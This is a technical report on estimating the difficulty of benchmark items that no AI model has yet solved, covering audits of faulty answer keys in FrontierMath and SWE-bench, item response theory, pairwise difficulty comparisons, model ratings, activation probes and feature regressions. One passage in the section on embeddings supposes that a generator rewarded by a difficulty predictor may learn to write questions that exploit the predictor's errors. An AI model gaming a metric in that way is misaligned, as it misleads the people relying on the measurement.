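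Epoch AI followed the AI-assisted review with a human one and released a corrected version on 12 June 2026. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. That is 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, about eight times the rate that the second reviews had found in 2024. Epoch AI corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% in Tier 4, the hardest group, so the hardest problems were not more likely to have errors overall. But it removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems, compared with less than 2% of the others.

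The FrontierMath v2 audit covered the whole benchmark, so selection did not inflate its finding that 42% of problems had errors. The rate among unsolved problems may have been higher, though some errors may not have prevented a correct answer from passing. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary from backlist, reports that scores rose after the correction, which suggests that at least some earlier failures came from the errors.

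### Errors in generated items

These fault rates don't apply to generated items. A program that builds puzzles from a correct solution method may make almost no errors, while a language model that writes a problem and its answer key without checking either may make many.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, provide some evidence on partly generated items. They used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong answer keys among 20,986 items in existing benchmarks. Their method extends the Rasch model with a ceiling for each item, the highest chance of success that an arbitrarily strong solver can reach. They fit each item twice, with ceilings of 100% and zero. The method flags an item if the zero ceiling fits better, which means that stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones do.

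One of the benchmarks, RM-Bench, tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. For its chat items, GPT-4o wrote the better response, a model then inserted factual errors to make the worse one, and people checked the result. The method flagged 15% of the items in the easy version, 13% in the normal version and 32% in the hard version. It flagged less than 1% of the items in multiple-choice versions of two mathematics collections. Many flagged RM-Bench items pair a brief response, labelled better in the answer key, with a detailed one that contains an inserted error but that a reader could still reasonably prefer.

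The 32% is more a warning than an estimate for a designer's own set. These items weren't unsolved, since models disagreed about them, and choosing between two texts is unlike solving a problem. A flag also doesn't prove an error. Across all the benchmarks, a check that relied on GPT-5.4 found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best answer.

AI can also introduce errors when it translates an existing problem. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 open problems stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of them. The translations passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that its reviewers aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

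### What a designer can check

The ceiling method can't help with the thirty unsolved items, because when every solver fails, a very high difficulty and a ceiling of zero explain the results equally well. Land and Bikel left out items on which every generative model gave the same answer, and they treat unanimous disagreement with the answer key as a warning sign in itself.

The designer can look for the same sign in the solvers' answers, which contain information that their scores don't. If all eight solvers answer 101, the key that gives 103 is probably wrong. If they give eight different answers, the item may be hard or its statement may be incomplete. But strong models sometimes agree on a tempting wrong answer, and Land and Bikel point out that it's impossible to tell this from a wrong key using the results alone. Even the full method is less reliable with few solvers. Among the 100 items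 it rated most suspicious, 98% were mislabelled when it used all 114 models, but only 71% when it used seven.

Anthropic recommends that every task have a reference solution, a known response that passes the grader. This proves that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts at least one correct response, but not that it accepts the others. Every task in SWE-bench Verified has a reference solution, yet most of the 82 faulty tasks had tests that rejected other correct solutions. The 20 unsolved tasks in CWE-bench could have the same fault, even though they have reference repairs.

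Human reviewers also miss some faulty items. In the worked example with 145 unsolved items, if reviewers reject 80 of the 100 faulty items and no sound ones, 20 of the remaining 65 (31%) are still faulty. Reviewers may find fewer of the faults in generated items that they can't solve themselves.

### Problems that may have no solution

No one can supply a reference solution for the open research problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI estimates that very likely at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of these problems have no solution that its programs could verify. The estimate combines very rough guesses about each problem.

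The uncertainty comes from how the programs check answers. Typically, a solver must produce a mathematical object with certain properties, and a program checks for them. If no such object exists, there is nothing to submit, and the program can't check a proof that none exists. An object may also exist but be too large to verify. Epoch AI left out problems that mathematicians generally believe to have no solution, but kept those without a consensus either way. It checks the programs for errors by testing them on problem variants with known solutions.

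A difficulty rating for such a problem can only state how hard it is if it has a verifiable solution, so the designer needs a separate estimate of the chance that it has one. Suppose that chance is 75%, and that the next model would solve the problem half the time if a solution exists. The model then has a 37.5% chance of success overall. If it fails, the chance that the problem has no verifiable solution rises from 25% to 40%, and after an independent failure by an equally able model, it rises to 57%. Further failures are therefore evidence that the problem is impossible as well as evidence that it is hard.

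Some items can avoid this difficulty by allowing either a proof or a disproof. According to Epoch AI, solvers of FrontierMath Erdős problems may submit a complete version of either, so a false conjecture still has a solution. Mathematicians chose or proposed the problems in both collections. A generator that invents conjectures without this selection may produce a larger share that have no solution.

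### Comparing observed and predicted difficulty

An item that turns out much harder than its description suggests may be faulty. Krsteski and Meyer turn this idea into a number, the residual. They predict a task's difficulty from information available before any agent attempts it, and subtract the prediction from the difficulty that the agents' results imply:

residual = observed difficulty − predicted difficulty

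Residuals are measured in standard deviations of difficulty within the task's benchmark. A large positive residual may point to missing information or a bad grader. A negative one may mean the agents had seen the solution in training.

Krsteski and Meyer illustrate the check with two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had discussed. Both had a predicted difficulty of 0.05. The observed difficulty of django-14725, the task with the unstated parameter, was 1.46, so its residual was positive (+1.41), as expected. The observed difficulty of django-11451, whose solution GPT-5.2 could reproduce from memory, was −0.51, so its residual was negative (−0.56), also as expected.

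Two cases that an audit had already identified are very little evidence. The two tasks also had identical predictions, so their residuals differ only because their observed difficulties do, and the observed difficulties alone would have separated them. Krsteski and Meyer did not test how many tasks with large positive residuals are faulty. A sound task will also have a large residual if the prediction misses what makes it hard, which may happen often because their predictions are only moderately accurate.

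The check also needs observed results. Both example tasks had some successes, with agents succeeding on 9.0% of attempts at the first and 71.8% at the second. With a shared prior, all thirty of the designer's unsolved items have the same observed difficulty, so ranking them by residual only reverses their ranking by predicted difficulty. An item that is predicted to be easy but that every solver fails is a good one to examine first for faults, though the prediction may be wrong.

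## Difficulty as predicted by the generator or another model

A language model can rate all thirty of the designer's unsolved items within minutes, without solving any of them. On human-written competition problems, such ratings can closely match the difficulty levels people assign. They match much less closely with which problems people or models get wrong. There is little evidence of how well they work on items no model has solved.

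### Four kinds of prediction

The simplest prediction is a *direct rating*, in which the model gives one item a number, such as 8 out of 10, or a label, such as "hard". In a *pairwise comparison*, the model picks the harder of two items, and a program turns many such choices into a score for each item. A *stated chance* is a model's estimate of the probability that a particular solver, often the model itself, will solve the item. An *activation probe* is a small statistical model that estimates difficulty from activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads the item, so the network doesn't have to be asked about difficulty.

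A predicted probability that a solver will answer an item correctly converts directly to the Rasch scale. A 1% chance puts the item's difficulty 4.6 logits above the solver's ability, and a 0.1% chance puts it 6.9 logits above. A difficulty rating such as 8 out of 10 can't be converted until someone compares ratings with actual results.

The designer can also roughly check the stated chances of success. If a solver had a 1% chance on each of the thirty items, ten new attempts per item would give about three successes, with only a 5% chance of none, so getting none would suggest that the forecasts were too high. An equally strong test of a 0.1% forecast would take 100 attempts per item. The designer can't reuse the old attempts, since the items were classed as unsolved because those attempts failed. The check tests only the average forecast, not whether the items are ranked correctly.

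### What the generator knows about its items

A generator may have a record of how it built an item, including the parameters, the intended solution and any trap it set, while another judge has only the text. Suppose two items each ask for the prime factors of a 600-digit number, and for one of them the generator chose two primes that are very close together. Fermat's factorization method finds such a pair almost immediately. Someone with the generator's record would know that this item is easy, but nobody could tell by reading the number.

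The record can also be misleading. Multiplying two primes is quick, so rating a factoring item by the work of building it would usually give a rating that is far too low. A rating based on the intended solution can be too high if there is a shorter one. For example, an item might ask for the 1,000th term of a sequence that starts 1, 2, where each later term is found by adding one to the previous term and dividing the result by the term before that. The generator may have intended an algebraic proof that the sequence repeats, but a solver can work out the first seven terms (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2) and see that it repeats every five. The generator may also call its problems extremely hard only because the designer asked for extremely hard problems.

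Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 language models questions from four exams, which the models had not written, along with the correct answers, and asked them to rate the difficulty. The ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the difficulty measured on real students, so having the answers was not enough to make them accurate. A generator also has the construction record, so its ratings could be better than these, or worse if knowing the solution makes every item look easy.

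### Ranking problems by pairwise comparison

Ballon and colleagues propose pairwise comparison specifically for problems that neither people nor models can solve. They used two leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges. Their largest test covered 1,876 algebra problems from Omni-Math, a collection of human-written competition problems.

A program first decides which problems to compare. Comparing every algebra problem with every other would take 1,758,750 matches, so each problem had only 36, for a total of 33,768. Ballon and colleagues chose 36 after having a smaller model judge up to 200 matches per problem, because the scores after 36 matches had a correlation above 0.95 with those after 200. In each match, the judge is prompted to pick the more difficult of two problems without solving them and to reply with a single letter.

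The program then fits the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each problem *i* has a score βᵢ (beta), and the chance that the judge picks it over problem *j* is

P(i judged harder than j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The probability that the judge picks problem i over problem j is 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)), where βᵢ and βⱼ are the problems' scores. This is the Rasch formula with the opposing problem in place of the solver. If one problem's score is a unit higher than another's, the judge should pick it 73% of the time. The program looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The designer's thirty items form 435 pairs, so a judge could compare every pair in both orders with 870 short requests.

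The scores describe the judge's choices. Ballon and colleagues point out that equal gaps in score mean equal odds, but these are the odds that the judge picks one problem over the other, not the odds that a solver succeeds. If a judge picks item 57 over item 12 every time, the model sets their scores far apart even if the items are almost equally hard. An item that wins all its matches has no finite score, just as an unsolved item has no finite Rasch difficulty, so programs usually add a penalty that works like a prior.

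On the algebra problems, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with human difficulty labels when o3 was the judge and 0.82 when Gemini was. The rank correlations were 0.78 and 0.80.

To test how the judge's mistakes affect the scores, Ballon and colleagues reversed a random share of its choices and refitted the scores. With 10% reversed, the Pearson correlation with the original scores fell by less than 6%. The same share of errors affected direct ratings and right-or-wrong results more. Each score is based on 36 matches, so random mistakes partly cancel out. The test doesn't cover consistent mistakes, such as always overrating problems with long statements.

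In another test, the judges compared 50 problems from the easiest tier of Omni-Math with 50 from the hardest. The average scores of the two groups were 2.56 standard deviations apart for o3 and 3.06 for Gemini. If each group's scores are normally distributed, a random problem from the hardest tier would score higher than one from the easiest about 96% of the time for o3 and 98% for Gemini. This is good evidence that the method can separate very easy problems from very hard ones, but the designer's thirty items would probably all belong to the hardest tier.

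The tier test also shows that the size of a gap between scores means little by itself. The two tiers were about six units apart, but scores for the full algebra set, which included both tiers, spanned less than about two units. Ballon and colleagues note that the spread depends on the number of matches. Distances from different runs therefore can't be compared without converting them to a common scale.

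### Agreement with labels and with results

The correlation of 0.80 is less impressive given how Omni-Math obtained its human labels. It gave each problem the rating that experts on a mathematics forum had given its competition. For competitions the forum didn't cover, it used GPT-4o to assign the ratings, with the known competitions as examples. Some of the agreement is therefore between language models. A judge might also do well by recognising the style of a particular competition, which wouldn't help with a newly generated item.

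The models' predictions agreed less with test results than with difficulty labels. On 787 reading-comprehension questions, the rank correlation with difficulty measured on human test-takers was 0.51 for o3 and 0.56 for Gemini. On 34 mathematics questions from an Indian entrance exam, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.32, though so few questions allow only a rough estimate.

The lowest correlation on the algebra problems is the one closest to the designer's question. o3 solved 83.5% of the problems, and its difficulty scores had a rank correlation of just 0.25 with its own failures. A perfect ranking would reach only about 0.64, because each result is either right or wrong and most are right. A correlation of 0.25 means that, about 69% of the time, a problem o3 failed had a higher difficulty score than one it solved, compared with 50% for guessing. Ballon and colleagues also report that the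 problems the judges got wrong in the tier test were not necessarily the ones they ranked hardest. Another model marked the answers, so some of the recorded failures may be marking errors, which would make the ranking look worse than it is.

The comparisons therefore reproduce people's opinions of difficulty much better than they predict a model's failures. They also ranked the algebra problems in much the same order as direct ratings did. The comparison scores had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the ratings from 1 to 10 that o3 gave each problem individually.

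### Ratings of exam questions

Exam questions provide a stricter test of difficulty ratings, because real students' results show how hard the questions are. But strong models can solve most exam questions, unlike the designer's items.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge of difficulty for students. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had the highest average rank correlation with student difficulty, 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. The correlation also varied by subject, averaging 0.41 over all models for the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admission test, but 0.13 for medical licensing questions. The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a rating is right.

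One explanation is that a model which finds a question easy can't tell what makes it hard for a student. For 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, more than 90% of the models answered correctly. Li and colleagues told the models to act as weak, average or strong students, but this typically changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging the difficulty ratings over these roles raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to averaging out noise, not to successful imitation of students.

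Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's ratings predicted its own mistakes. Averaged across models, a question the model got wrong had a higher rating than one it got right only 56% of the time (67% for GPT-5). Their conclusion that models lack insight into their own limits is too strong, because the models had the correct answers in front of them and were rating the questions as an exam designer would, not forecasting their own success. But the result does show that a general difficulty rating is a poor substitute for a model's stated chance of answering correctly.

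The most capable models may also label almost every item easy. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) prompted models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with the known levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and counts a two-level error four times as heavily as a one-level error. GPT-4.1 did best among the prompted models, with 0.578 at its least random setting. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on questions with known levels, reached 0.625.

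GPT-5 at its default setting labelled no question hard. It called 57% of the hard questions easy and the other 43% medium. The newer GPT-5.4 called 92% of the medium questions easy, along with 57% of the hard ones. Wang and colleagues warn that a model with this bias may also fail when a designer asks it to write questions at a chosen difficulty.

The models ranked questions by difficulty much better than they labeled them. At default settings, GPT-5's labels had a kappa of only 0.198, compared with 0.447 for GPT-4.1, but its rank correlation was 0.457, close to GPT-4.1's 0.503. GPT-5 got the order partly right but put the boundaries between difficulty levels in the wrong places. A designer who needs only a ranking could therefore find such a model useful despite its inaccurate labels.

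Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of boundaries because the judge never places an item on a scale. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested both methods with the same six judges on questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and the certifying exam for physician assistants (PANCE). Each question appeared in at least 40 comparisons, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the rank correlation with difficulty for human examinees.

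| Judge | USMLE, direct rating | USMLE, comparison | PANCE, direct rating | PANCE, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

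Comparison did better in eleven of the twelve cases, but the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, picked the harder question in only about 64% of pairs, though its accuracy exceeded 80% when the two questions were furthest apart in difficulty. On the USMLE questions, it changed its choice in 17% of pairs when the two questions appeared in the opposite order, which is a good reason to use both orders.

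Most judges came close to their best correlation after 10 to 15 comparisons per question. More comparisons didn't make a poor judge accurate. For Gemma 3 27B on the USMLE questions, the correlation rose only from 0.16 with five comparisons per question to 0.17 with forty. A large number of comparisons also isn't always necessary. A single direct rating per question by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, reached correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 on the test questions of the two exams. That was about as good as the best combination of comparisons, ratings, simulated exam results and simple text features that Xiong and colleagues built from the other models.

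The same team also tried to teach judges what makes a question hard. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), Claude Opus 5 studied hundreds of questions with their measured difficulty and wrote guidelines for judging new ones. According to these guidelines, a question is easier when the clues all point to one answer and harder when some clues mislead or several options look plausible, while its length matters little. With the guidelines, judges used more of the rating scale, but their ranking of new questions did not consistently improve. In pairwise comparisons, the order of the two questions influenced their judgments more than it did without the guidelines. The patterns may be real but too hard for a judge to spot in a new question.

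These results don't transfer directly to unsolved items. A strong model may underrate the difficulty of an exam question because it solves it easily, but that can't be why it underrates an item it fails. The generator may still underrate its own item because it has the intended solution, even if it couldn't have found that solution from the item's text.

### What a model's answers and activations reveal

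A model's attempts at a problem can provide information about difficulty that the model doesn't state. Bao and colleagues rewrote each problem in seven ways that kept its meaning, for example by reordering the conditions or translating it into Chinese, and measured how often the model's answers to the seven versions disagreed. They also measured how much the model's answers varied across several attempts at the original wording, how long its solutions were, and how uncertain it was about each next token.

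On two sets of human-written mathematics problems, disagreement between versions had rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.53 with the share of other models that failed each problem. Token uncertainty reached only about 0.25. But the useful signals were much weaker on problems that the model itself got wrong.

| Signal | Problems the model solved | Problems it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between reworded versions | 0.49 | 0.18 |
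| Variety of answers to the same wording | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Length of the solution | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for unsolved items. Some of the drop may occur because the problems a model fails are mostly hard for other models too, which leaves less variation to predict. The designer's thirty items have no variation, so nobody can compute such a correlation for them until a solver succeeds.

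In one example from Bao and colleagues, all eight models failed a multiple-choice problem about a card on a checkerboard. When one of the models, Qwen3-8B, answered the seven reworded versions, it chose four different options, including the correct one twice. Such scattered answers suggest guessing, but they don't show whether the model was close to a solution or had no idea how to begin.

Bao and colleagues also asked models to rate difficulty from 1 to 5 and to estimate their chance of answering correctly. Outside mathematics, these estimates were positively related to other models' failures, but less strongly and consistently than disagreement between versions was. A stated chance is easy to interpret, but it may not be the most informative signal.

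Activation probes recover more information about difficulty, at least when the training data resemble the test data. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) used linear probes, which predict difficulty as a weighted sum of a model's activations. For each model, the study recorded activations on 500 problems of known difficulty, at the end of the prompt and before the model began its answer. It fitted the weights on four fifths of the problems, then predicted the difficulty of the rest.

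The best probes had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty measured from human results on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and 0.81 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. On school mathematics problems, where difficulty was measured from language models' results, the best probe reached only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for models. The school problems also differ from the contest problems in other ways, so the source of the difficulty measure may not explain the whole gap.

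The lower figure is more relevant to designers, because future solvers will be models. Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the probes while a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, improved through reinforcement learning. The probe for human difficulty became more accurate, while the probe for model difficulty became less accurate. If that pattern holds more widely, designers would need to refit a probe fitted to today's solvers as models change.

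A probe can't learn from unsolved items, since it needs known difficulties for training. The designer would have to train it on the 70 solved items and apply it to the other 30. The weighted sum would give each unsolved item a difficulty estimate, possibly higher than any in the training data, but good predictions within the range of the solved items don't show that the probe works beyond that range. Probes may also work especially well on contest problems because models may have read discussions of how hard those problems are, and no such discussions exist for a newly generated item.

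### Can a model rank what it can't solve?

The case for using comparisons on unsolved items depends on four premises:

1. Judging which of two problems is harder takes less ability than solving them, because a judge can go by the topic, the conditions and the methods that seem necessary.
2. On problems with known results, judgements based on such cues agree with difficulty.
3. The cues are related to difficulty in the same way on problems that nobody has solved.
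4. A judge's mistakes vary from one comparison to the next, so they largely cancel out over many comparisons.

Comparing the difficulty of two questions plausibly takes less ability than solving them. A student who can't answer either may still see that one needs a theorem from next year's course. The tests by Ballon and colleagues don't separate this ability from the ability to solve the problems. Their prompt told o3 not to solve them, but o3 reasons before it replies and could solve most of them, so it may have worked out parts of the solutions anyway. It couldn't rely on complete solutions when comparing items that no model can solve.

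How well a model's judgements agree with known difficulty depends on the measure of difficulty. Scores from o3 agreed closely with the difficulty labels of competition problems but only loosely with o3's own failures. The failures matter more to a designer who wants to know which items the next model will solve.

The premise about unsolved problems is the least certain. Consider an item that asks for three whole numbers, negative ones allowed, whose cubes add up to 29. A solver can find 3, 1 and 1 in seconds. If the target is 42 instead, the known solution consists of 17-digit numbers, and mathematicians found it only in 2019 after an enormous computer search. If the target is 31, there is no solution, because the sum of three cubes never leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 9. The three items have almost the same text. A judge might rank 42 as the hardest because the case is famous, but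 a new equation would have no reputation to go by. The judge also has to pick one item from each pair, so even an impossible item receives a score.

A judge's mistakes don't always cancel out either. Forty comparisons per question barely helped Gemma 3 27B, which suggests that much of a weak judge's error is systematic. Different judges may also share the same biases, as the models in Li and colleagues' study of exam questions seem to have done. This may be true of o3 and Gemini, whose close agreement Ballon and colleagues treat as a strength because it means that the scores don't depend on one model.

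Ballon and colleagues claim that their method suits problems nobody can solve. They acknowledge that leading models score highly on all three of their datasets, which weakens the evidence for that claim. They reply that the high scores underline the method's value, since it needs no answer key, human results or record of models' successes. A designer can therefore apply it to the thirty items when other measures fail, but checking that the resulting order is correct does require results.

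Even if all four premises held, the ranking would be less accurate within the unsolved set than across the whole benchmark, because the unsolved items differ less from one another in difficulty. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.80 with true difficulty over all 100 of the designer's items, and the unsolved items are the 30 hardest. If scores and difficulty are both normally distributed, the correlation among those 30 is only about 0.57. If the correlation over all 100 items is 0.40, which is closer to the results on exam questions, the correlation among the 30 hardest is about 0.22.

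The designer can test the uncertain premise without waiting for a better model. The weakest of the eight solvers will have failed some items that others solved. The designer can have it rank those items by difficulty and compare its ranking with the stronger solvers' pass rates. Poor agreement would be a clear warning, while good agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because items that no current model can solve may be hard for different reasons.

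The same items can show whether knowing how an item was built helps the generator predict its difficulty. The designer would ask the generator to forecast each item's pass rate twice in separate sessions, once from the text alone and once with its construction record, and compare both forecasts with the results. The studies of ratings, comparisons and probes by Ballon, Li, Wang, Xiong, Bao, Lugoloobi and their colleagues all used human-written items, so they couldn't test this. The effect may also differ between generators, because a program that records exact parameters has different information from a language model that writes a problem and then explains how it meant the problem to work.

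## Difficulty predicted from features of the item

The 70 items that the designer's solvers solved can help estimate the difficulty of the 30 they didn't. Most of the 70 have both successes and failures, so the Rasch model gives them finite difficulties. If the harder ones tend to need more steps or rarer knowledge, those features may distinguish the difficulty of items 12 and 57, which have identical results but different content.

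The designer would proceed as follows:

1. Fit the solvers' abilities and the items' difficulties, using the items with mixed results.
2. Describe every item, solved or not, by its features, which are numbers such as the length of the statement or the count of steps in the solution.
3. Fit a regression, a formula that predicts difficulty from the features, on the solved items.
4. Apply the formula to the unsolved items.

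The ratings are useful only if the features capture what makes an item hard and the formula still holds for items harder than any yet solved. Researchers have tested the first condition on thousands of items, nearly all from existing benchmarks and exams. They have much less evidence from these tests about whether the formula holds for harder items.

### Adding up component operations

In the linear logistic test model, an item's difficulty is the sum of the difficulties of the operations it requires. Netík and Martinková (2026), in *Response-Free Item Difficulty Modelling for Multiple-Choice Items with Fine-Tuned Transformers*, credit the model to Fischer (1973). An analyst counts how often item *i* requires each operation *k* and writes the count as qᵢₖ. Each operation has a weight ηₖ (eta), and the item's difficulty is

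bᵢ = c + qᵢ₁η₁ + qᵢ₂η₂ + … + qᵢₖηₖ

where *c* is a constant. This sum takes the place of the item's own difficulty in the Rasch formula, so the solvers' responses determine the weights directly.

Suppose the generator writes word problems that combine three operations. From the responses, the designer estimates that each equation a solver must set up adds 0.8 units of difficulty, each conversion of units adds 0.4, and each split into separate cases adds 1.1, with a constant of −2. Item 12 needs three equations and four case splits, so its difficulty is −2 + 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.1 = 4.8. Item 57 needs five equations, two conversions and one case split, so its difficulty is −2 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4 + 1.1 = 3.9. The model ranks item 12 as harder, although every solver failed both. Cui and colleagues found a weight of the same kind for school problems, which are two units harder when they require deriving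 a rate.

Because items share weights, the model can give a finite difficulty to an unsolved item, which the Rasch model can't do by itself. But if an operation occurs only in unsolved items, its weight has no finite estimate, and neither does the difficulty of any item that contains it.

The sum also rests on strong assumptions. The fourth case split must add as much difficulty as the first, and two items with the same counts must be equally hard. The solver must also use the method the analyst had in mind, not a shortcut.

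### From operations to embeddings

Someone has to choose and count the operations, which takes time and may miss features that affect difficulty. Truong and colleagues replaced the counts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. Llama-3-8B turned each question, preceded by a short description of its dataset, into 4,096 numbers. The predicted difficulty is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights again come directly from the solvers' responses. On both training and test data, this version predicted responses about as well as a model that gave every question its own difficulty. The questions came from existing datasets, and Truong and colleagues had removed those that all solvers got right or all got wrong, so at least one solver had solved each remaining question.

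Truong and colleagues also used the predictor to train a generator. They gave a language model a target difficulty and rewarded it for questions whose predicted difficulty was close to the target. When the generator wrote 64 candidates and kept the best match, the average error was 0.12 units for targets from the training set and 0.15 for new ones. These errors compare the target with the predictor's estimate, so they don't show that solvers would find the questions as hard as intended. A generator trained this way may also learn to write questions for which the predictor's estimates are wrong.

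In a further test, Truong and colleagues gave 35 language models two sets of 1,000 generated questions in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark on which a model passes by declining a harmful request. For eight models kept out of the fit, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with abilities estimated from the original ones. This result is encouraging for generated items as a set, but it doesn't check the difficulty of any single item.

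### Which features a generated item can supply

The main kinds of feature differ in what the designer needs in order to compute them.

| Feature | How the designer gets it | Reference solution needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and dependencies | Count the steps in a solution, and how many use the result of an earlier step | Yes, unless a program can derive them from the item's parameters |
| Length | Count the characters in the statement | No |
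| Rubric grades | Have a model grade the item against written descriptions of each level | For some grades |
| Embedding | Have a model turn the text into numbers | No, though adding the solution often helps |
| Token entropy | Measure a model's uncertainty along a line of reasoning about the item | No |

A program that builds puzzles may provide an exact count of the steps in the solution. A language model that writes a question may also supply a solution, but for an unsolved item that solution may be wrong, in which case the step count is for an argument that doesn't work.

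A model can grade an item on a rubric of several features related to difficulty, and a regression can then be used to weight the grades. This may work better than a single rating of difficulty. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) summarises a study by Razavi and Powers in which a regression on features that GPT-4o had extracted from exam questions agreed better with measured difficulty than GPT-4o's direct ratings did. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade coding tasks on a rubric. One scale measures how much logical reasoning a task needs, from 1 for mechanical execution to 5 for deep reasoning about edge cases and the behaviour of the system. Others cover specialist knowledge, how unusual the task is, and how hard a solution is to verify. Grading the complexity of the solution requires a reference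 solution.

Embeddings are easy to compute, but Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Messier*, a large collection of agents' results, that they mainly encode what a text is about, not how complex the task is. For example, the item that asks for three cubes adding up to 29 and the one that asks for three adding up to 42 would have very similar embeddings, though they differ greatly in difficulty.

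Across 9,299 tasks in that collection, predictions from an embedding of the instructions had a rank correlation of 0.263 with difficulty relative to other tasks in the same benchmark. Adding the correct answer and descriptions of the environment and the available actions raised it to 0.298. By this measure, a designer who doesn't know the answer would therefore predict difficulty only slightly less well.

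Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives token *v* the probability p(v), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

which is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it considers two tokens equally likely. In the method that Krsteski and Meyer used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about a task. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then reads this reasoning and yields an entropy at every position. The regression uses summaries of these values. Predictions improved when the summaries described how entropy rises and falls along the text as well as its average. The method needs no solution, so it works for any generated item. On an unsolved item, though, the reasoning may follow a wrong approach with great confidence, and low entropy would then make a very hard item look easy.

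### Predictions for coding tasks

Ge and colleagues applied the four-stage procedure to coding benchmarks whose tasks people had checked. Besides the two versions of SWE-bench, they used GSO, where an agent has to make a program run faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it works through a command line. Their regression chooses the weights *w* and the constant *c* that minimise

Σ (bⱼ − w·fⱼ − c)² + λ‖w‖²

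where bⱼ is the fitted difficulty of task *j* and fⱼ is its list of features. The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the regression from fitting accidents of the training data. This method is known as ridge regression.

They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Perfect predictions score 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

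In the table, the first four columns of results cover new tasks from a benchmark whose other tasks were in the training data. The last two cover benchmarks that were absent from the training data. The baseline uses only the agents' past success rates and treats all tasks alike. The upper bound is a Rasch fit whose data include the results it predicts.

| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Pro, unseen | GSO, unseen |
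|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Rubric grades | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Upper bound | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.913 | 0.912 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the features close a little over half the gap between the baseline and the upper bound. On Terminal-Bench, they close about 30%. For unseen benchmarks, the rubric grades alone give the best predictions, and adding the embedding makes them worse, perhaps because embeddings encode the phrasing of particular benchmarks.

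On the two unseen benchmarks, the rubric grades close a little under 40% of the distance, about as much as the features do when trained on data from those benchmarks. But the baseline is weaker for unseen benchmarks because it relies on a model's raw success rate elsewhere, so some of the gain may come from better estimates of the agents rather than of the tasks. Ge and colleagues advise designers to treat these predictions as a coarse first estimate.

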